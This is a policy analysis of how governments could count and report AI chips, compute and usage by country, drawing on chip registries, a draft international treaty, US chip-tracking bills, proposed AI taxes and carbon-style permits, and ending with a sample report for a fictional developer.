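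Countries would have an incentive to join because a separate agreement would bar those without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods that suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. The threat of losing imports would still have less effect on China, which makes some AI chips of its own.

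### An international registry of AI chips

The first phase of Belfield's chip agreement is a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identifier. The agreement then adds random audits and records of each transfer. In their paper on governing AI through compute, Sastry and colleagues discuss a version in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to the registry.

Suppose Nvidia registers 10,000 chips when they leave the factory. A Taiwanese server maker reports receiving them, and later reports selling 6,000 to a data centre in Malaysia and 4,000 to one in Brazil. Anyone with access to the registry can add up the TPP in each country, or the TPP each owner has worldwide. Unlike the monthly US reports, such a registry could include chips in the United States and remove chips that had broken down.

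Like customs records, the registry would not show who rents the chips. Chips sold before it opened would also be hard to cover. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips would matter even if new ones soon outnumbered them, because the danger they fear depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system. They also doubt that owners would register old chips voluntarily, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some.

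### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose much more than a registry. They want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, because they think it could kill everyone. Their draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body that receives declarations from all member states.

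The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require prior approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of models trained before the treaty would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. By the paper's estimate, DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the limit for a new model. The draft counts each run both in the number format the developer used and in its 16-bit equivalent, and uses the higher figure. The 2024 proposal for quarterly US reports did not specify which count to use.

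Member states would have to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents, measured by computing power or memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have a combined TPP of about 253,000, about 1/47 of the level at which the US rule of November 2026 requires a licence.

| Declaration | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Register of clusters | Location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available | Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then at least every 90 days |
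| Transfer of chips | Any planned move, within a country or between countries | At least 14 days before the move, which needs approval |
| Training run above 10²² FLOP | Code, data and estimated FLOP | Before training starts |

Broken or surplus chips stay on the books until the technical body certifies their destruction.

The rack of 72 Nvidia chips that turned up in Shanghai would have counted as a cluster by itself. Malaysia would have had to register the rack after the buyer there received it, and to ask for approval two weeks before anyone moved it. A smuggler would have moved it without approval, but the next inspection could have found it missing.

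The registers would come closer than any other proposal here to a country-by-country report of capacity. Every member would report its chips four times a year, in enough detail to convert them into a common unit. A government could adopt the registers even if it rejected the ban on training, since counting chips does not depend on how many FLOP a developer may use.

In return, members would have to accept much less confidentiality than the IAEA offers. The technical body would have to protect secrets from outsiders, but it would pass everything it received to the United States and China. Malaysia, for example, would give two rival powers a list of every large cluster on its territory. The paper's reason is that neither power would trust a neutral body to check the other.

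The paper acknowledges that there is no political will for the treaty and that verification could leak sensitive information. It suggests introducing the treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures.

### How inspectors could check the figures

Inspectors could first compare the registers with sales records. Scher and colleagues think tracking new chips from the factory is feasible because so few companies make them. If Nvidia's records show 50,000 chips sold to buyers in a country and the country declares 42,000, its government has to find the other 8,000 or explain where they went.

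During a site visit, an inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 1% of the chips at a site are missing and the inspector asks to see 300, chosen at random by serial number. The chance that all 300 are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding a gap. Small thefts are harder to detect. If one rack of 72 chips is missing from a site with 30,000, the same check will miss it almost half the time.

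Satellites and electricity records are more useful for finding undeclared sites. According to the paper, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The treaty's threshold of 16 is far below that, so enforcement would depend heavily on domestic police, sales records and whistleblowers.

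If an undeclared site looks suspicious, a member can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council must first agree by consensus, and the United States and China would be its only initial members. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

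Checking what the chips are doing is harder than counting them. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables at sites that are supposed to do only inference. Operators could also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of them to check that the results match. These methods would help distinguish training from inference in each country, but they would not show which country the users are in.

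Location features in the chips would allow checks without a visit. A server sends a message to the chip, which replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 37 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up without extracting the chip's secret key.

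Locating chips by how quickly they reply is precise enough to catch most smuggling to China but may not be precise enough for national statistics. Even a reply within one millisecond could come from up to 100 kilometres away, so it can't show whether a chip is in Singapore or just across the water in Johor.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. An inspector can count them exactly and read their serial numbers, while uranium leaves residue in pipes and every measurement of it has some error.

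Nuclear material is useful only to someone who has it, so the IAEA can treat the location of plutonium as the place where someone could misuse it. A compute agency would need to know who is renting chips as well as where they are, because a company can rent chips in another country.

AI chips are also ordinary commercial goods. Governments license nuclear operators individually, and few businesses need plutonium, but hospitals, banks, film studios and universities use AI chips and replace them every few years. A reporting threshold as low as 16 chips would cover many organisations that are not trying to build superintelligence. A higher threshold would keep the system manageable but leave out clusters that could become dangerous as software improves.

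Software progress is the most serious problem for any fixed threshold. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, so the IAEA can use the same significant quantity for decades. But according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after three years a run of about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would train a model that once took 10²⁴. To have the same effect, the treaty's limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 H100 equivalents to less than one.

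The draft treaty deals with this by banning research that makes training more efficient, which the paper concedes is controversial. Without such a ban, a reporting system would have to either lower its threshold regularly and accept more reports, or keep the threshold and collect figures that show less about who could build a dangerous model. Belfield's plan has a related weakness, since he assumes that the best models will keep needing more compute. He writes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if that stopped being true.

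The Non-Proliferation Treaty places its main reporting duties on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI reporting system that exempted the leading AI powers in the same way would leave out the United States and China, which together have about four-fifths of the AI compute supplied since 2022.

### Chip-location bills in the US Congress

The Chip Security Act could soon make some location checks compulsory by directing the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip sales and chipmaking equipment. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December 2026, but it has passed one every year for the last half century.

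The bill's supporters and the chip industry have disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but put nothing in writing. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out its chips would have to install software that can track the chips for US government audits, which makes it much harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

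*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which allows the mechanism to be "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination instead of a signal from the chip. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year after the bill became law to impose it. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects mainly that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can bring the chips back in time. Her objection is sound, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice.

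The provisions that Rehman quotes require the mechanism to show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden country, but they do not require Commerce to add up chips by country. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the government to know "what country" each exported chip goes to. Commerce could calculate totals by country if it collected regular inventories, but those totals would leave out chips that stay in the United States.

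### The US-China dialogue on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

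Describing the agenda on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

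Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced any exchange of figures on chips, compute or use. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other the locations of their declared strategic weapons in a classified annex. Washington and Beijing could exchange national chip totals in the same way. But Washington restricts chip sales to China to stay ahead, so it may not want to reveal the size of its lead, and Beijing has similar reasons to hide the gap.

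Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety. The two leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

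## Proposed taxes on compute and tokens, and the missing tax base

Governments exchange country-by-country tax reports because nearly all of them tax profit, and the reports may help them find profit that companies have moved abroad. No tax on AI is as widespread. A few governments have begun to tax parts of the industry and many politicians want to go further, but they disagree about what to tax, and that choice determines which country gets the revenue.

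### What a shared tax base provides

A tax base is the quantity on which a government charges a tax. When many countries tax the same quantity, they have already settled what a report should count. Their rules on profit differ, but a Danish company and a Japanese tax office mean much the same thing by "profit before income tax", so the OECD could add a column for it without inventing a unit. Governments have not settled on a common measure among chips, TPP, FLOP and tokens.

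A tax base also comes with records that outsiders check, unlike a developer's count of its own FLOP. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that companies already know how to file tax returns, governments know how to audit them, and tax offices can check new filings against the records they hold on many AI companies. A company that wants to show the tax office a low profit usually wants to show its investors a high one, which limits how far it can misstate either figure.

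A tax gives the country receiving country-by-country data a use for it. An official who spots a mismatch between profit and staff can open an audit that may bring in money. Companies also use the data for the global minimum tax, which aims to make large groups pay at least 15% in every country. A temporary shortcut lets them work out what they owe from their country-by-country reports. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that negotiators extended the shortcut to the end of 2027. A Portuguese official who learned that an American developer had sent users in Portugal a trillion tokens could do little with the number, because value added tax (VAT) depends on the price, not the number of tokens.

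*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) describes options for American governments, from water fees to a tax on layoffs, without recommending any one over the others. Six of the possible tax bases could plausibly support a country-by-country report.

| Base | Source of the figure | Comparable over time | Ease of moving it abroad | Country that gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Audited accounts | Yes, but some developers have none | Easy on paper | Wherever the group books the profit |
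| Sales | Audited accounts and bills | In money, but not in amount of use | Hard, because customers stay put | Usually the user country |
| Chips | Sales and customs records | Only after conversion to a common rating | Easy before installation | Host or exporting country |
| Electricity | Meters | Yes, but the work done per unit keeps rising | Easy for new sites | Host country |
| FLOP | Developers' logs and estimates | Yes, but the value of each FLOP changes | Easy, above all for training | Host country |
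| Tokens | Billing logs | Poorly, since models count them differently | Hard if the tax follows the user | User country |

### Profit and sales

Existing tax reports already include profit, but Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A country that relied on taxing profit would collect nothing from them, however many people there used their chatbots.

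The companies that do earn money from AI also sell advertising, groceries and office software. Faivre and Cen suggest that such companies could report their AI profits separately or put the AI business in its own subsidiary. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would levy a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It would also force a much sharper split between AI and other businesses. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*, an AI company would have 90 days to separate from any non-AI business, after which the two could not share directors, own each other's shares or lend to each other. xAI would presumably have to separate from SpaceX, the rocket company it is part of.

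Profit is also easy to shift, because a developer could move the rights to a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, as the drug company in the earlier example did with its patent.

Sales are harder to shift because customers don't move abroad to lower a developer's tax bill, and a company has sales even when it makes a loss. Many governments outside the United States already tax digital and cloud services as consumption and collect the tax through the seller, as Faivre and Cen note. VAT is therefore the closest thing to an existing tax base for AI use. But it does not lead to a shared report, because France needs only the French sales figure to collect French VAT. VAT also misses people who use chatbots for free.

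A tax on sales can favour the host country instead, depending on whose sales it covers. A draft by Senator Ron Wyden would tax the gross receipts of data centre services in the United States, wherever the people using the models live. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that Wyden will chair the Senate's tax committee from 2027. Akin, a law firm, expects Congress to find it easier to remove data centres' tax breaks than to pass the new tax. The companies that would pay are among its likely clients, so it has some reason to stress the risk of new taxes, but several Republicans have proposed similar cuts to tax breaks.

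### Chips and electricity

A government could tax chips once, when a buyer installs or imports them. Customs and sellers' records would show how many chips to tax, but a flat charge per chip would be unfair to owners of less powerful chips. At $1,000 a chip, the owner of an H100 would pay about 6.3 cents per unit of total processing performance (TPP), while the owner of Nvidia's newer B200, rated at 36,000 TPP in the version for eight-chip servers, would pay 2.8 cents. Charging by TPP would remove this difference, but chips' capacity to serve users has grown much faster than their TPP.

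Host governments may not want the tax. Ramzanali lists sales tax exemptions among the ways American states have helped pay for the AI boom. Governments that waive equipment taxes to compete for data centres are unlikely to agree on a common tax.

Lawmakers have got furthest with taxes on electricity. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen think is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In August 2026 Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a federal tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity a year, or a constant load of about 20 gigawatts.

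Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move computing to places with lower taxes. Few would do so to avoid a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, all sixteen would use about 210,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, and the tax would be about $2,100 a year, or 0.4% of the purchase price.

An electricity meter cannot separate AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind an ordinary web search counts as AI use if the search data later help to train a model. They suggest that a tax could instead depend on a company's marketing, so that a firm selling an "AI product" would pay on all its data centre activity. That would be easy to administer and might discourage exaggerated advertising, but two firms doing the same work could owe different amounts because one did not call its product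 AI.

The Salinas bill would matter for reporting even if its tax raised little. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, where export reports do not cover them. The federal tax would require operators of all but the smallest data centres to file yearly figures with the tax authorities. It would also give the government a firmer legal basis for collecting data than it had for the emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, which it abandoned in 2024.

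### FLOP and rented compute

Taxing computation would cover training as well as inference. The simplest version, which Faivre and Cen discuss, is a sales tax on data centre compute. If a developer rents $50 million of server time, a 2% tax costs it $1 million. The amount follows the market value of the chips, so nobody has to rate them. But a company that runs its own data centres buys no server time, so it would not pay the tax on its own computing. Five US companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, so the tax would fall mostly on their customers and smaller rivals.

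Internal use has no price to tax, so a government could include it only by charging for a physical quantity. It would have to count either FLOP or chip-hours, which give only an upper limit on FLOP. Faivre and Cen add that taxing any kind of training might discourage smaller companies that adapt existing models for special purposes.

Training also doesn't have to happen near a model's users. A developer could train in whichever country taxed it least and serve the finished model from another, so a FLOP tax in one country would probably push the largest training runs abroad before it raised much money from them.

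### The token tax

A token tax is meant to avoid this by taxing AI use where the user is. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, urge researchers to give token taxes priority. They propose a surcharge on the developer's bill, so at a 10% rate a developer that bills a customer $1 would pay the government 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the developer bills the customer, so Greece or Argentina could collect it without having any AI data centres. Small AI companies and businesses that use AI to serve their own customers would pay nothing.

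The proposal makes the compute provider responsible for checking the developer's figures, because the provider runs the model and can keep its own logs. It would work through three kinds of audit in order:

1. It compares the developer's token count with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If it can't confirm the count, it applies a standard rate based on the average number of tokens that this kind of model uses, with separate rates for different languages. The idea comes from the way Norway taxes oil.
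3. If that fails too, the developer must show an independent auditor how the model generates its text.

Counting is difficult because a token is not a standard unit. The same sentence can contain a different number of tokens depending on the model or the language. A developer could also divide text in a way that produces fewer tokens, or quietly answer with a cheaper model. Before replying, many models write "reasoning" that outsiders cannot see. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the first two audits, so for now every check would need the third, which companies will resist most because it exposes their trade secrets. Their comparison of taxes still rates the token tax "high" for auditability.

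Some of this machinery seems unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, a tax office needs only the invoices, which accountants already check, and not the number of tokens. The proposal is then effectively a sales tax on AI. Its advantage over a FLOP tax also shrinks. Irwin and colleagues imagine a developer that halves the FLOP needed for 1,000 tokens. A FLOP tax would halve although the text was worth as much as before, while they expect the token tax to stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but if the developer passes on the saving by halving its price, a 10% surcharge halves too.

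The compute provider would also struggle to divide the money between countries, because it rarely knows where the users are. The developer's bills would not reliably show this either, since the bill for the hotel receptionist in Lisbon went to Germany.

The receptionist's request would be exempt in any case, since a hotel is a business. The exemption is meant to avoid distorting investment, much as VAT falls on the final consumer. But VAT eventually taxes the hotel room, while the token tax would never reach AI that a company uses to make something else. Faivre and Cen consider the opposite, taxing companies' use of AI, on the grounds that this is what replaces workers. A country table would count mainly private subscribers under the first design and mainly firms under the second.

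Irwin and colleagues consider the objection that the tax would slow innovation or drive developers abroad. They reply that governments could wait until AI profits are very large and then phase the tax in. Moving abroad would not help a developer much, since it would still owe tax on its Greek customers. Another objection is that cheaper AI spreads further and benefits more people, as cheaper steam power did. They answer that a threshold would let AI spread before the tax applied, and that unemployment and inequality would matter more than somewhat higher prices. They accept that the tax would be expensive to administer but expect it to raise far more than it costs, though they estimate neither amount.

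The largest gap in the token tax is that it would miss companies that download a model and run it on their own chips, because they buy no tokens. The paper's remedy is more research on chip registries and on hardware that reports its own use. The token tax would therefore depend on the kind of compute reporting that a tax base was supposed to make possible.

U.S. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill to tax AI tokens in August 2026. An AI company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Both rates would rise with unemployment above 5%. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

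A developer with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe $300 million under the revenue test. It would owe more on its tokens only if they were worth more than $15 billion, which might happen if it gave much of its service away or used its own models heavily. Most companies would probably pay on revenue, so the Treasury would learn little about tokens.

### Tradable permits for training compute

Governments could ration compute instead of taxing it. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published as Christoph's own view, proposes capping the total compute that developers may use for high-risk training runs in a given period. Developers would buy permits, many at auction, and could trade them.

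The number of permits a developer needed would depend on how safe independent evaluators judged it to be. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 1.5 × 10²⁶, nearly twice as many. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the limit, and some of the auction money could pay for auditors in poorer countries.

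The model is the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Governments issued too many permits at first and the price collapsed, but Christoph notes that the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. Other policies and cheaper renewable power contributed to that fall, so permits account for only part of it.

Permits would create a shared reason to count compute, because nobody can enforce a cap without adding up what everyone has used. They would also set the unit of measurement. But the count would cover only the largest training runs and would not show where people use the models. Christoph admits that developers might split their work into runs below the threshold. If only some countries joined, developers could also train in the others. Participating countries would have to divide the permits or the auction money, which would raise the same dispute as deciding who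 may tax.

### Why countries have not agreed on a base

Governments have already failed once to share out the right to tax digital companies. Pillar One, one of two parts of a 2021 international plan negotiated through the OECD, would have covered groups with more than €20 billion of revenue and a profit margin above 10%. The countries where their customers live could have taxed a quarter of the profit above that margin. A group with €100 billion of revenue and €30 billion of profit has €20 billion above the margin, so customer countries would have shared the right to tax €5 billion. A loss-making AI developer would have owed them nothing under Pillar One.

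In Bloomberg Government's *UN Digital Tax Talks Are Unlikely to Succeed Where OECD Failed* (2026), Tax Foundation economist Alan Cole explains that Pillar One stalled because giving one country more to tax means giving another less, and the countries that expect to lose do not consent. In AI, the United States would have the most to lose from a rule that favoured users' countries, since most of the largest developers are headquartered in the US.

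More than a dozen countries have imposed digital services taxes, which take a share of large technology companies' local revenue. On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that taxes American companies this way, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). It is unclear which law would allow such a tariff. The Supreme Court had struck down many of his earlier tariffs in February, and the 10% tariff that replaced them could last only 150 days. The threat may still deter governments whose countries export heavily to the United States.

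The European Union is considering its own levy, proposed by António Costa, who chairs meetings of its national leaders. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports that it would apply to companies with more than €750 million of worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in Europe. Country-by-country tax reports also have a €750 million threshold, so the companies liable for the levy should already be filing them. Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant, and every member state must agree to an EU tax.

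That requirement weakens Irwin and colleagues' answer to the danger of an American veto. They recommend that a group of willing countries adopt the token tax together, and cite the EU's privacy law and AI Act as rules that survived American opposition. The EU could adopt both laws by majority vote, but a single member state could block an EU tax.

The other part of the 2021 plan, the global minimum tax, took effect in many countries, but on 5 January 2026 negotiators exempted American groups from two of its main rules. Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside allowances for staff and buildings, the group would owe another €10 million to reach the 15% minimum. Germany can collect that €10 million if the parent company is German, but if the parent is American, neither the United States nor any third country can collect it under these rules.

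The low-tax country can still collect the €10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax. Bloomberg Government lists Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and many EU countries among those that have one. The agreement therefore favours the country where a company books its profit, and gives a country where the company only has users no claim on it. It also makes the figures that American groups report less useful to foreign tax offices.

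Talks at the United Nations have moved in the opposite direction. The draft convention would let a country tax part of the income from an activity if the value, market, revenue or economic activity arises there. Norway, Portugal, France and the United States could probably all claim a right to tax income from the Lisbon request. Cole objects that the draft has no method for deciding whose claim prevails, so companies may pay tax twice on the same income. The Tax Foundation generally favours lower taxes on business, but the objection does not depend on that. Such a convention would give governments a reason to want figures by both host and user country, but no method for combining the two.

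### When a data centre makes its user taxable

A developer does not necessarily owe tax on its profits in a country merely because its model runs there. Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, normally a fixed place of business. Under the OECD's guidance on its model treaty, a website does not count as one, but a server can if the company has it at its disposal and uses it for a central part of its business.

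An American developer that owns racks in a Norwegian colocation hall and answers customers' requests on them could well be taxable in Norway. If it rents cloud computing by the hour, it probably is not, because the provider controls the machines. The case is harder if a provider builds a hall to one developer's design and reserves every chip in it for that developer for ten years. A Norwegian tax office could argue that the machines are at the developer's disposal, and the developer would reply that it is only buying a service. In May, the trade journal Tax Notes International (2026) ran a cover article on how data centres fit into the international tax rules.

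Even if the rented hall counts as a taxable branch, Norway might collect little tax. The OECD's guidance divides profit largely according to where people make the important decisions, and few of the developer's staff may work at the site. The hall's status still affects reporting, because if it is not a taxable branch, the developer's country-by-country tax report has no Norwegian row for it, even if half of the developer's compute is there.

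### Reporting without a tax

Some people would reply that none of this matters for reporting, because governments can agree on a unit and a purpose without involving tax. Christoph similarly writes that an effective permit system needs a measurable unit, clear monitoring rules and a way to make compliance easier than evasion. Countries have accounted for nuclear material in kilograms for half a century without taxing it, and the US reports on chip shipments use TPP.

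The reported figures might be more accurate without a tax. Faivre and Cen expect that companies facing an AI tax would relabel activities as something else, or split into several firms to stay below a threshold. Companies have less reason to do this if reporting a high number does not raise their taxes, though they may still want to hide their capacity from rivals.

Without a tax, though, governments need another way to pay for checking the reports. Faivre and Cen report that the US Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the government's standards institute in 2026, including up to $10 million for the centre that works on AI standards. They point to the fees that American tobacco companies pay towards the cost of their own regulation. A similar fee could support a reporting office, and if it were small and did not rise with the reported figures, it would give companies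 little reason to distort them.

The harder condition to meet is that the countries receiving the reports share a purpose. Governments that worry about smuggling or dangerous models seem able to agree on one for reporting the location of chips, and the United States already has a unit for it. Governments in general are much further from agreeing on a purpose for reporting the use of models. The EU counts ChatGPT's users because it regulates large online services, but a government without such a law has little reason to ask how many of a developer's tokens went to its residents, except to claim a share of the revenue. Worldwide figures on use are therefore more likely to come after a tax on AI sales than before one.

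## What the cases share, and a sample report for one developer

Five of the eight systems in this table are in force. Malaysia's law and the token tax are still plans, and the US Commerce Department apparently never adopted the quarterly compute reports it proposed in 2024.

| Case | Who files | Unit | Threshold | Country split | Recipient | Exchange | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
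| Tax reports | Parent company | Money, staff | €750 million revenue | Every country of tax residence | Parent's tax office | Automatic, between tax offices | Tax office; peer review of governments | Set by each country |
| US compute reports (proposed) | Developers, cluster owners | Operations | 10²⁶ per training run; 10²⁰ a second per cluster | None guaranteed | Commerce Department | None | Follow-up questions | Under the Defense Production Act |
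| US chip shipment reports | Sellers | Chips, TPP | None | Five countries | Commerce Department | None | Sellers' customer records | Seller loses an exemption from licensing |
| Malaysian disclosure law (planned) | Data centre operators | Chips, electricity | Not announced | Malaysia only | Malaysian government | Confirmation to US officials on request | Chips against electricity use | Not announced |
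| EU energy reports | Data centre operators | Energy, water, power | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Host country and municipality | EU database | Each state sees its own sites | Consultants' review after filing | None in the regulation |
| EU user counts | Very large online services | Monthly users | 45 million EU users | Each member state | The public | Not needed | Yearly independent audit | Fines |
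| Nuclear declarations | National authorities | Kilograms | All material in peaceful use | Each country, by plant area | IAEA | None | Inspectors, cameras, seals | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Token tax (proposed) | Developers | Money billed, tokens | Small companies exempt | Country of billing | That country's tax office | Not needed | Compute provider, then auditor | Standard rate replaces the count |

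In the five working systems, filers mostly report figures they already keep for their own reasons. Companies draw up accounts, chip sellers issue invoices, data centres pay for electricity and fuel factories weigh the uranium they buy. An official who doubts a number can ask for the document behind it. A developer that rents its chips could provide the cloud company's bill, but one that trains on its own chips has only its own logs.

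The authorities also have some power over each filer. A tax office has jurisdiction over companies resident in its country, the Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse a seller a licence, and an EU state has jurisdiction over buildings on its soil. Very large online services comply because they want European users. Similarly, a country with no data centres could put pressure on a developer only by threatening its local sales.

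The systems differ most in what happens after filing. Tax offices pass the figures on, the European Commission publishes totals, and the nuclear agency keeps the accounts confidential but tells other governments whether it found a problem. Checks on the figures vary just as widely. The Commerce Department would have asked only a short list of questions about compute, but it could have verified the answers by inspecting a company's premises and taking sworn testimony, under a provision of the Defense Production Act that it cited in the Federal Register. The EU's energy regulation gives no such powers, though operators must keep a record of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years.

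None of the eight systems collects data on both computing power and user numbers. The US reports cover computing power but not the people who use the models. The EU's user counts and the token tax are based on customers and leave out the chips.

### A template for an invented developer

Everything in this example is fictional except the chip's rating and the legal thresholds. The developer has its headquarters in country A, where it owns 100,000 H100-class chips. It rents 30,000 more in B and 20,000 in D from a cloud company based in C. Of its 50 million monthly users, 40% live in A, 5% in B, 15% in D and 40% in E, which hosts none of its chips.

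Its report for one year has a row for every country where it has chips or users:

| Country | Own chips | Rented chips | Aggregate TPP (millions) | Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Other chip-days (millions) | Monthly users (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 0 | 1,583 | 2.592 × 10²⁶ | 29.00 | 20.0 |
| B | 0 | 30,000 | 475 | 0.864 × 10²⁶ | 8.45 | 2.5 |
| D | 0 | 20,000 | 317 | 0 | 7.30 | 7.5 |
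| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,375 | 3.456 × 10²⁶ | 44.75 | 50.0 |

The chip columns show averages for the year. If the developer had rented 60,000 chips in B for six months and none for the other six, it would still enter 30,000, while a count on 31 December would show 60,000 or zero. The European Commission also uses a weighted average when a data centre's installed power changes during the year.

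The developer calculates aggregate TPP by multiplying its number of chips in each country by the H100's rating of 15,832. "Other chip-days" are those not used for large training runs. The chips in A were available for 36.5 million chip-days (100,000 × 365), of which one training run used 7.5 million. The other 29 million include time spent answering users, running smaller experiments and sitting idle.

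The template needs two attachments, much like those of the tax report. One lists each supplier of rented chips, its ultimate parent's country, and where the chips are. In the other, the developer explains in free text how it worked out its users' countries and which users it could not count, such as people who reach the model through another company's product. A company based in Country C runs a third of the developer's chips, but Country C has no row in the main table and would appear only on the list of suppliers.

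### Four totals for the same 150,000 chips

Counted by each of the four meanings of "where", the same chips produce these totals:

| Country | Host | Operator's home | Developer's headquarters | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 60,000 |
| B | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 7,500 |
| C | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 22,500 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Total | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

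The user column divides all the chips by each country's share of users. It is only a rough guide, because it includes the chips used for the large training run and treats every user alike. Excluding the chips used for that run leaves the developer with about 122,600 available on average, and E's share falls from 60,000 to about 49,000.

Subtracting the user column from the host column gives a kind of trade balance in computing. A hosts 40,000 more chips than its users account for and B hosts 22,500 more, while D hosts 2,500 fewer and E 60,000 fewer. These figures would interest a minister in E who worries about dependence on foreign systems, but they do not show which countries' chips serve E's users. To show that, the developer would have to report how much computing each of its three host countries provided to each of its four user countries, which takes twelve figures instead of four.

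The template therefore needs a separate location rule for each figure. Chips and FLOP count toward the country where the chips are located, users toward the country where they live, and suppliers toward the country where their ultimate parent company is based. If some developers reported rented chips in the supplier's home country and others in the host country, nobody could add their reports into consistent country totals.

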